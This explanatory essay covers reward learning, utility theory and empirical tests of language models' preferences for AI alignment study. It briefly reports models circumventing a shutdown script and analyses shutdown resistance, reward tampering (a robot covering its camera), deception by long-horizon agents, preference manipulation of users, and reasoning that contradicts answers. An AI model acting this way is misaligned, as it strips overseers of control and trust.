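### Learning a reward from people's choices

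Nobody knows how to write a reward function for "give a helpful answer", so developers of language models estimate one from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to give answers that score highly. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks answer i over answer j is

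P(i over j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer that is one unit ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is two units ahead wins 88%. So if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73%, A must beat C 88% of the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact condition for a single scale to fit. The logarithm of the odds that answer i beats answer j must equal the difference in their rewards, rᵢ − rⱼ, so the log odds must add up to zero over any series of comparisons that returns to its starting answer.

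The committee that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A fails this test. Suppose its three members are raters comparing answers, so that each majority is two to one. The log odds are ln 2, or about 0.69, in each comparison, and they add up to 2.08 around the cycle. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward, which predicts an even split on every pair. Each rater's preferences are transitive, but the reward model captures none of the two-to-one majorities.

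*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that when at least three raters draw their rankings from a common random process, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of possible answers grows. The second result gives limited cause for concern, because a single cycle among thousands of answers is enough to satisfy it, and that cycle may involve only answers that nobody would want the system to give.

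*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) surveys some newer methods that represent cycles explicitly. In Nash learning from human feedback, for example, developers estimate how often people would prefer one answer to another, without assuming a common scale. They then train two language models against each other, each to give answers that people would prefer to the other's. With our three raters, the best strategy is to give each of the three answers a third of the time.

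Inattention can distort the scale as well. Suppose A is the best answer and C the worst, but A's advantages are subtle, while C's faults are obvious next to B. Raters prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 52% of the time and B to C 62% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if raters see each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest reward, because B wins 55% of its comparisons and A only 52%. Xing constructs an example of this kind. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different language models, Xing also finds cycles too large to be sampling noise. B comes first in the example because Bradley–Terry ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a general fact that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often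 it beats the others.

An even split between two answers is therefore hard to interpret. The answers may be equally good, the difference may be hard to see, or a rater may have a preferential gap between them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a rater who must pick one of two answers she can't compare may pick differently next time, and so appear irrational. Developers could test for a gap by slightly improving one answer, as the raise did for the woman choosing between law and music.

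Combining many people's choices raises Harsanyi's problem of how much weight to give each person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that a learned reward can act as a hidden social welfare function. If developers simply pool the comparisons, a rater with a slight preference counts as much as one with a strong preference, even if nobody chose that weighting.

### Reward and utility

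A training algorithm uses reward to change a system, whereas we infer utility from the system's choices, and the two need not agree. Suppose a designer rewards a game-playing system for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. A system that seeks coins and one that just runs to the right will earn the same reward throughout training. If someone then moves the coin, the first system will still go to it, as the designer wanted, but the second will keep running to the right.

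Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* for the point that a trained system's effective utility function often differs from its reward function, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. So a designer can't conclude that training will produce an agent with the intended goal, even if that goal satisfies all five axioms and the reward function expresses it perfectly. Levine thinks a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

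A system might also come to care about the reward signal itself. The signal is a physical event, so an agent can prefer that it happen. Utility isn't part of any outcome, so our concert-goer can't choose it instead of a seat. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward signal, meant to indicate success, whenever its camera shows a clean floor. A robot that cares about the floor will clean it, but one that cares about the signal may do just as well by its own standard to tape a picture of a clean floor over the lens. The second robot still isn't pursuing utility, because its utility function represents its preference for the signal, just as the first robot's represents its preference for clean floors.

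### Will capable agents maximise expected utility?

Levine gives two reasons to expect that they will. Reinforcement learning trains agents on an explicit objective, and competition may eliminate agents whose inconsistencies others can exploit. The coin example weakens the argument from training. The argument from competition applies only to weaknesses that rivals find. An agent with incomplete preferences can also protect itself by remembering which options it has turned down. Levine also notes that exact maximisation would require unlimited computing power, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

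Even if these arguments succeeded, their conclusion might not rule out any behaviour. The dean's candidate paid $60 to end up with the contract she started with. If outcomes consist only of contracts and money, no utility function fits her preferences. But if outcomes are whole histories, we can give a utility of 1 to the history in which she makes exactly those trades and 0 to every other history. She then maximises expected utility by making the trades that lose her $60. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes the same construction for rewards, in which the system gets +1 whenever it does what a chosen rule prescribes and −1 otherwise. If the rule is to drive in circles, a robot that does so until its battery dies maximises its reward.

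We therefore can't infer anything about what capable agents will do from the claim that they maximise expected utility until we limit what their utility may depend on. If utility may depend only on the agent's money at the end of the year, an agent that paid for a pointless series of trades would refute the claim. But the axioms don't supply this limit. An agent that cares only about the distant future may have reason to deceive people now, while an agent that cares about being honest at each step may not. Both can satisfy the axioms, so we need evidence about the particular system to know which kind it is.

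If we know what an agent wants, we can learn a lot about its beliefs from its choices. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that perform well when experimenters change their surroundings. Suppose an agent wants to cure a patient, and a hidden condition determines which of two treatments works better. The experimenters vary the probability of the condition and record the probability at which the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must expect the treatments to work equally well, which gives an equation for its estimates of their effects. By repeating this for other variables, the experimenters can recover an approximate causal model of the environment. But if they don't know what the agent wants, many combinations of goals and beliefs will fit its choices, as they did for Amy and the lost dog.

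### Are preferences the right target?

AI developers who hope to make systems safe often aim to satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist" and trace it to four assumptions:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises a utility function.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility.
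- A system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They object that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. A system given only our tenant's preference for the flat near her office couldn't predict that a week of bad sleep might change her mind. Designers usually treat choices that don't fit a utility function as random noise. They assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected utility, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. But people's departures from the theory are often systematic, like the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, and designers who assume random noise will mistake them for preferences.

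Learning people's biases along with their preferences doesn't easily solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even favouring simpler models can't rule out absurd explanations of behaviour. If a person always picks tea over coffee, her choices fit two explanations equally well: she likes tea better and chooses well, or she likes coffee better and always chooses what she likes least.

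Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated. An assistant that met its standard might ask the tenant whether she sleeps lightly before it recommended a flat. It could also refuse to help with a cruel request, whereas expected-utility theory doesn't distinguish between kind and cruel preferences. Developers would still have to train systems to meet the standard. If they did so by asking raters which of two answers met it better, they could run into the same cycles and inattention as before. The advantage is that raters would be answering a more specific question than which answer they prefer.

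Preferentist approaches also have trouble when a system can change its users' preferences. Suppose a woman gets 6 units of satisfaction a month from balanced news and 3 from angry commentary, but a month of commentary would change her tastes so that she got 9 units from it. A system that maximised her satisfaction over a year would show her commentary throughout, because that would total 3 + 11 × 9 = 102 units, compared with 72 for balanced news. The year of commentary would be worth only 36 units by her original tastes. Broome's argument implies that we can't simply add numbers from her old and new rankings, but a training algorithm that records her ratings will add them anyway. Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing its users in ways they would not want.

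Using only her original tastes would remove this incentive, but the system would then have no reason to help her acquire better ones. It might steer her away from a music course because she doesn't yet enjoy music. The designer has to decide which changes count as improvements, and so has the same problem Pettigrew faced in weighting a person's future selves.

### Switching an agent off

Designers can sometimes make an agent safer by giving up an axiom. Researchers have tried this on the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The problem is no longer purely theoretical, since some language models have circumvented a shutdown script in tests.

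In 2024 Thornley proved a theorem about why the shutdown problem is hard. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the theorem and criticises it. An agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2.

| Action | Chance that the button is pressed | Expected utility |
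|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9.2 |
| Leave alone | 50% | 6 |
| Press | 90% | 2.8 |

The agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed. If it preferred shutting down, it would try to get the button pressed. Thornley proves this without assuming full expected-utility theory. He assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is available, that it prefers a higher chance of a better lottery, and that it is indifferent to swapping equally good parts of a lottery. He also assumes that it plans by backward induction and doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

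Completeness isn't among these conditions, and Thornley proposes dropping it. If the agent has no preference between carrying on and shutting down, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to interfere. The lack of preference must be a preferential gap and not indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer to carry on if its task became slightly better. Thornley's agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It tries to do well in however much time it has, without preferring more time to less.

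Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in simple grid games. An agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. The reward encourages it to choose short and long games about equally often and to collect as many coins as possible in each. According to Thorstad, the agents did nearly as well as possible on both measures.

He objects that such agents sacrifice too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent plays the long game, while Thornley's agent alternates between the games and averages 1.5 coins. If the long game offered 100 coins, Thornley's agent would average only 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A defender could reply that the designer can set the length of a run, so the agent doesn't need to extend it. That reply works when people know how long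 a task should take, but not when the agent has to keep itself running through unexpected trouble to finish.

Benavoli and colleagues would give up the continuity axiom instead. They first consider an agent that adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task. If obeying is worth 50, the agent will disobey for any task worth more than 50, and raising the value of obedience only raises that threshold. They therefore use lexicographic utility, with obedience as the first entry and the task as the second, so that no task can outweigh an instruction to shut down, however valuable the task is.

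The earlier objection to lexicographic preferences also applies here. If the first entry is the probability of obeying, the agent will neglect its task to raise that probability by one part in a trillion. The simplest version of the design also has a loophole. An agent that obeys whatever instruction it receives has the same first entry whether someone tells it to shut down or to continue, so its second entry gives it a reason to stop people from telling it to shut down. The designer would have to define tampering with the instruction and include it in the first entry as well.

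Thorstad doubts that we need to give up any axiom. He thinks Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, and that a request could change what the agent prefers to do. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down could change an agent's beliefs. Suppose carrying on would normally be worth 10, but the request convinces the agent that there is a 20% chance of a disaster worth −100 if it carries on. Carrying on is then worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and the agent will prefer to shut down. A request could also change the agent's options. Interfering with the shutdown button after a request is an act of disobedience, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care about that. It would then violate Thornley's condition that the agent not care about interference in itself.

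Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used uncertainty to similar effect in their off-switch game. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot instead waits for a user who knows the plan's value to approve it or switch the robot off, the expected value is 6. But if the user judges wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove, in their version of the game, that a robot with an imperfectly rational user will remain under supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what the user wants.

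The off-switch robot can satisfy every expected-utility axiom and still let its user switch it off, because it already aims at what she wants, just as Thorstad's agent already cares about disaster or disobedience. Thorstad reasonably argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe must defend the assumption that agents will care too little about disaster or disobedience to heed an emphatic warning. A designer who relies on an agent's concern for people must likewise defend the assumption that the agent has this concern, because rewarding a system for helpful behaviour doesn't guarantee that it cares about the people it helps.

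### Penalising incoherence

In *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using the axioms to train AI systems as well as to describe them. A language model would answer many artificial choice problems and be penalized in training according to how badly its answers violate the axioms. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the test compares the model's answers only with one another.

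For probabilities, the penalty is the sure profit that someone could make by betting against the model. Suppose it gives both rain and no rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6. A bettor who stakes half a unit against each will gain 0.3 on the one that doesn't happen and lose 0.2 on the one that does, so the penalty is her sure profit of 0.1. The penalty is zero only when the probabilities are coherent.

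The test for preferences uses the model's shopping choices. Suppose the model spends $100 on basket X when basket Y would have cost $90. Later, at different prices, it spends $100 on Y when X would have cost $95. Each purchase suggests that the model prefers the basket it bought, so the two conflict. The conflict disappears if we infer a preference only when the rejected basket was more than 5% cheaper, so the penalty is 0.05. Andrews describes a further penalty for choices among investments, based on whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain them all.

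These penalties rest on representation theorems. If a model incurs no penalty, some coherent agent could have given the same answers, so no further test of those answers could reveal incoherence. Andrews cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent, but he doesn't report a training experiment of his own.

A designer would have to choose the axioms carefully. Andrews notes that full expected-utility theory penalises caution about unknown probabilities, though such caution may be desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty. The shopping test could also interfere with Thornley's proposal, because an agent with a gap between two baskets may buy one today and the other tomorrow, which the test would count as a conflict. Training on the test's penalty could therefore remove gaps that a designer wanted to keep.

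Andrews warns that coherence doesn't make a system's objective good. After the arsonist altered Omohundro's book-loving system, it could burn books without penalty as long as its preferences about which ones to burn were consistent.

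## Do language models choose as if they had utility functions?

Andrews proposed penalising a language model in training when its choices conflict. Even without such penalties, many models give answers that are fairly consistent with one another. Researchers disagree about whether these answers come from one set of preferences, from several, or from a regular way of answering questions that has little to do with how the models would act.

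### From answers to a utility scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. The most capable included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, because a model's answers can vary.

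They then fitted a formula that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone and resembles the Bradley–Terry model. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average μ with a variance σ², and assumes that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, x wins with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73% of the time.

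Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility or that they had rarely compared. For larger models, the fitted utilities more accurately predicted comparisons left out of the fitting. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes contained a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

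Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it read a description of the outcome. In larger models, these formulas predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the models' answers. This suggests that the ranking corresponds to something inside the model, but information can be present in a model's activity without affecting what it chooses.

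### Does forcing a choice create the pattern?

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will choose from every pair, whether or not it has the complete preferences that the axioms require. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness. They checked how consistently a model favoured the same outcome when they changed the order of the two options, and larger models were more consistent.

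When GPT-4o had no clear favourite between two options, it tended to answer "A" whichever option was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Critics could take this as evidence that the question format produces the answers. Mazeika and colleagues reply that always giving the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They average the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and found that the fitted utilities then predicted other comparisons better.

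Their example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. When the sum was $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. So position decided the answer only when the options were close in value.

This is a good reply to the charge that the answers are meaningless. It is weaker evidence of indifference, because averaging would improve the fit if position affected the answers for any reason. The car example could also show a preferential gap, like that of the woman choosing between law and music. A small improvement like her raise, such as $3,100 instead of $3,000, would help distinguish a gap from indifference, but the jumps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large.

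The format can't easily explain the low rate of cycles, because answers unrelated to the outcomes would produce many more. The ranking didn't depend much on wording either. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages, with different labels for the options, with typing errors, and after long passages of unrelated software code.

A stable ranking can still measure something other than what the researchers intended. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But their prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model may compare them as pieces of news. Suppose you hear that someone in Norway has recovered from malaria. The recovery is good news, but you also learn that someone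 in Norway had malaria. You might be less pleased than by the same news from a country where malaria is common, even if you value both lives equally.

The calculation also magnifies small differences in utility. It models the utility of saving N lives as a ln N + b, where a and b are fitted for each country. If a is 0.3 for two countries and b differs by 0.69, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of 0.69/0.3, or about ten to one. A change of wording might produce a modest difference between fitted utilities, which can then look like a huge difference in the value of a life.

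### Lotteries, delays and open questions

We chose the traveller's utility for Bangkok to fit her choices between gambles. Mazeika and colleagues instead obtained their scale from how reliably a model chose one outcome over another, so they could then test whether the scale also fits gambles. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and nothing has 0, an even chance of either should have 0.5. They found that the average gap between a gamble's fitted utility and its expected utility was smaller for larger models.

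The error also fell for lotteries with no stated probabilities. One such lottery is a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028, whose utility should be the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by their chances. Across the models, this error had a correlation of about −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

This is evidence for something close to expected utility, but passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for satisfying the axioms. An agent could satisfy every axiom and fail the test, because how reliably it chooses between outcomes might depend nonlinearly on its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. It could also have a small average error and still violate the axioms by making Allais's choices in the few cases where one option has a certain outcome.

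Choices about time fit the theory less well. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 immediately and another sum after a delay of up to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted its choices closely, as it often does for people. Suppose the value of a sum after n months is the sum divided by 1 + 0.1n. Then $1,000 now is better than $1,050 in a month, which is worth about $955. But $1,050 in 25 months is worth $300, while $1,000 in 24 months is worth only about $294. An agent that always discounts from the present in this way will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change its mind two years later, much like the person who planned to gamble in Allais's case.

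Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and separately fitted utilities to the possible answers. The largest models named the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Their rankings therefore carry over imperfectly to a different kind of question, though these questions are also hypothetical.

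Another experiment bears on Omohundro's claim that agents will protect their utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models gave lower utilities to reversals of their stronger preferences. This fits his claim, but disliking a described future is not the same as acting to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show models resisting changes.

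### Testing the axioms separately

A model's choices can fit a utility function well overall and still violate particular axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested small models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 families separately on each of the four axioms. The models that can generate reasoning before answering satisfied all four axioms more often when they did so.

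The completeness test had a model compare options such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow in both orders. The model could answer "Indifferent", but calling the options incomparable counted as a violation. The transitivity test had it compare, in pairs, three options such as lying to save a life, staying silent and letting someone die, and telling a truth that leads to a death.

In the tests of continuity and independence, the model's own preferences have less influence on its answers, because the prompts tell it to maximise its monetary gain. The continuity test offers a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, as p rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passes if it changes its answer only once. But an agent that refused the gamble at every p below 100% would pass, even though it would violate the continuity axiom.

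In the published example of the independence test, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Someone who makes Allais's choices would still pick the first option, because it is at least as good however the draw turns out. These results show that reasoning helps a model apply a goal consistently, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would violate independence if it were free to take risk into account.

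Tak and colleagues left the goal open in some other tasks. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned first, it took a gamble almost exactly when the average winnings exceeded the sure sum, so its utility was close to linear in money. It also strongly preferred betting on red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to making the same bet on an urn with an unknown mixture. That choice alone doesn't violate Savage's axioms, since the model might assign red a lower probability than black in the unknown urn. It would violate them if the model also avoided the unknown urn when betting on black.

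The fitted utility changed easily. When Tak and colleagues told the model to pretend to be afraid, it refused nearly every gamble. The instruction may have given the model new preferences, or the model may have been predicting how a frightened person would answer.

### Steady rankings and unsteady odds

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models that answered without reasoning first. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. It had to reply with a single label.

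A language model produces a label by scoring every possible next word or symbol and turning the scores into probabilities. The formula for this conversion has the same form as one economists use to describe a person who maximises a randomly varying utility. Buchanan and Foster can therefore read an open-weight model's scores as utilities, up to a change of scale. But any scores can be read this way, so the reading alone doesn't show that a model is coherent. Coherence depends on whether the model's scores for the same portfolios agree from one prompt to the next.

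They agreed well in some respects. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, transitivity was between 0.957 and 1.000 for eleven of the models and 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The position of the options had a large effect, which Buchanan and Foster removed by averaging the two orders. When both options were the same portfolio, Claude 4.5 Haiku typically put about 96% of its probability on one label.

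The models did worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option to a menu leave the odds between the first two unchanged. If a model picks portfolio A 80% of the time and portfolio B 20%, the odds are 4 to 1, and they should still be 4 to 1 after we add a portfolio C that is plainly worse than both. Despite the similar name, this condition is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing two lotteries with a third.

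| Model | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Change in log odds per point of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 |

Gemma's score of 0.122 means that adding C multiplied or divided the odds by about 15, while Llama's 0.920 means a factor of about 1.2. Llama looks much more consistent partly because it is less decisive. The last column shows that its odds hardly change with expected return. If we divide the change in log odds by the last column, adding C had about the same effect as a change of 1.8 percentage points in expected return for Gemma, and 4.1 for Llama. These figures are rough because the scores are averages over many menus.

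Expected-utility theory requires only that adding C not reverse the ranking of A and B, so the odds of choosing A over B can change. Buchanan and Foster conclude that rankings stayed relatively stable while the strength of preference did not. That instability is more of a problem for Mazeika and colleagues, whose scale depends on how often a model chooses one outcome over another. If irrelevant options can change those frequencies, we should trust the order of the fitted utilities more than the distances between them.

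Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much risk each model would accept. They scored a portfolio with return μ and standard deviation σ as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from 0.0031 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Offered a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%, Qwen should prefer the second (8.8 to 5.6) and Ministral the first (about 4.5 to 0.1). Both attitudes are consistent with the axioms, but an investor who left the choice to a model would get a different portfolio depending on which one she used.

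### One ranking or several?

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the inconsistencies are too structured to be noise. They gave seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, four tasks of 50 items each. In three of the tasks, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The fourth came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should sacrifice.

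Each model compared every pair of items in both orders under four versions of the instructions, with random letters as labels. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

One such cycle could be an accident, so Chawla and colleagues used a more general test called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. Choices based on a single ranking meet this condition if the same kind of independent noise affects every item. Chawla and colleagues averaged how far the models' choices fell short of it across all triples, then compared the result with 1,000 sets of answers simulated from the best-fitting single ranking. For nearly every model and task,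 the actual average shortfall was too large to be sampling noise.

Mixing different prompts can't account for the excess, because it remained when they looked at each combination of instructions and order separately. On the moral task, it ranged from about 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B.

A language model with a single ranking can still fail the test, because Mazeika and colleagues let some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0, with a variance of 9 for A and 0.5 for B and C. Their formula then implies that A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, but that A beats C only 64% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. However, Thurstone's formula can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because the item with the higher average always wins more than half the time.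 Such cycles are therefore better evidence against a single ranking than the average shortfall is.

To explain the inconsistencies, Chawla and colleagues return to an idea from voting. Our committee had a cycle although each of its members had a consistent ranking, and a language model might behave like such a committee. It learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values. In their formula, the model first picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ and otherwise follows that ranking, so the chance that it picks item i over item j is

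αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ),

where θᵢₖ is the score of item i in ranking k and σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. If i is two units ahead and αₖ is 0.2, the chance is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 80%.

They allowed up to five rankings and calculated the effective number of rankings for each case. Two rankings count as 2 if they are equally common, and as less than 2 if one is rarer. An asterisk marks an estimate that the fitting procedure could not determine reliably.

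| Model | Moral choices | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A formula with more rankings can fit almost any data better, so Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture on pairs of items they had left out of the fitting. It matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral choices and half-lives. Its advantage was small or absent on jokes and city populations.

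Describing people's answers to the moral task also took several rankings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. Averaging over everyone would have hidden this disagreement. Gemma 4's single ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the most common one.

The factual tasks count against the idea that a model with several rankings has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third by population in two of its fitted rankings and forty-first in its main one. Different values can't explain that gap, because a city's population is a matter of fact. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The same confusion could affect moral choices, where we have no list of correct answers to check against.

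The mixture also doesn't explain every inconsistency. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4's moral choices, but those choices still had an excess shortfall of about 3.3 points. One was also enough for OLMo 3's answers about half-lives, which had an excess of 7.7 points. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between items could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they found. In their simulations, the method became less accurate with five rankings, so we shouldn't put much weight on figures close to 5.

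Asking a model for several comparisons in the same conversation could test the idea further. If the model adopts one ranking at a time, its answers should agree with one another more within a conversation than across conversations. If they don't, the mixture may just be a flexible way of describing errors.

### Does the fitted preference move the model to act?

We usually expect someone who wants an outcome to work for it. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do this. They predicted held-out choices between outcomes with 94.4% accuracy, then offered a model the outcome it preferred to see whether its work would improve. The work it produced with this offer won only 51.2% of comparisons, while the work it produced when simply told to try hard won 76.8%.

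The effect of the plain instruction shows that the models could have done better work, so the offer failed for some other reason. The models may not have believed it. A person who prefers a kayak to a bicycle won't work harder for a kayak she doesn't expect to receive, and expected-utility theory doesn't say she should. But the models may also have had nothing to gain, if their answers recorded only which outcome sounded better.

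Tak and colleagues published an answer that makes this second explanation easier to imagine. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose between $20 and $30. In its reasoning, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal preferences and couldn't receive money, discussed what the question might be testing, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then chose the $30. The choice contradicted the reasoning, so written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. Still, the example suggests that a model may treat a question about money as a puzzle about what the user wants to hear, and it could solve such puzzles consistently without wanting any of the outcomes.

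Binmore treats preference as a pattern in choices. On his view, a model that answers consistently has preferences over its answers, but we could credit it with preferences over kayaks or lives only if its actions showed a similar pattern. On Dietrich and List's functionalist view, a preference must motivate the agent. Zhou and Ackerman's result is evidence that these fitted preferences don't motivate the model, at least when the reward is only promised.

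Training can change both a model's answers and the utilities we infer from them. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow chosen values of β, and its choices between portfolios closely matched those values. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to agree with a simulated assembly of American citizens, which raised its agreement on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, however, the share of answers naming its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Neither result shows what the model would do with real money or real power.

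I think a fitted utility is best read as a summary of a model's answers to a certain kind of question. For the larger models, one ranking often summarises those answers well if the options aren't close and the instructions stay the same. For some models, several rankings predict the answers better than one does, especially on moral questions. Neither kind of summary has yet been much use in predicting how much effort a model makes, and we would need evidence from what a model does to claim that it pursues the outcomes it ranks highly.

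All the models discussed here are weaker than the leading systems of October 2026, and the studies provide mixed evidence about how those systems would behave. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles and smaller errors about lotteries as models grew. But Gemma 4, the second-largest model that Chawla and colleagues tested, needed more rankings for jokes than its smaller predecessor. Most of the models also answered without reasoning first, whereas many newer systems reason at length and use tools to carry out tasks. When a system spends a budget or edits someone's files, its choices have consequences, and researchers could test whether the utilities fitted to its answers also predict those choices.
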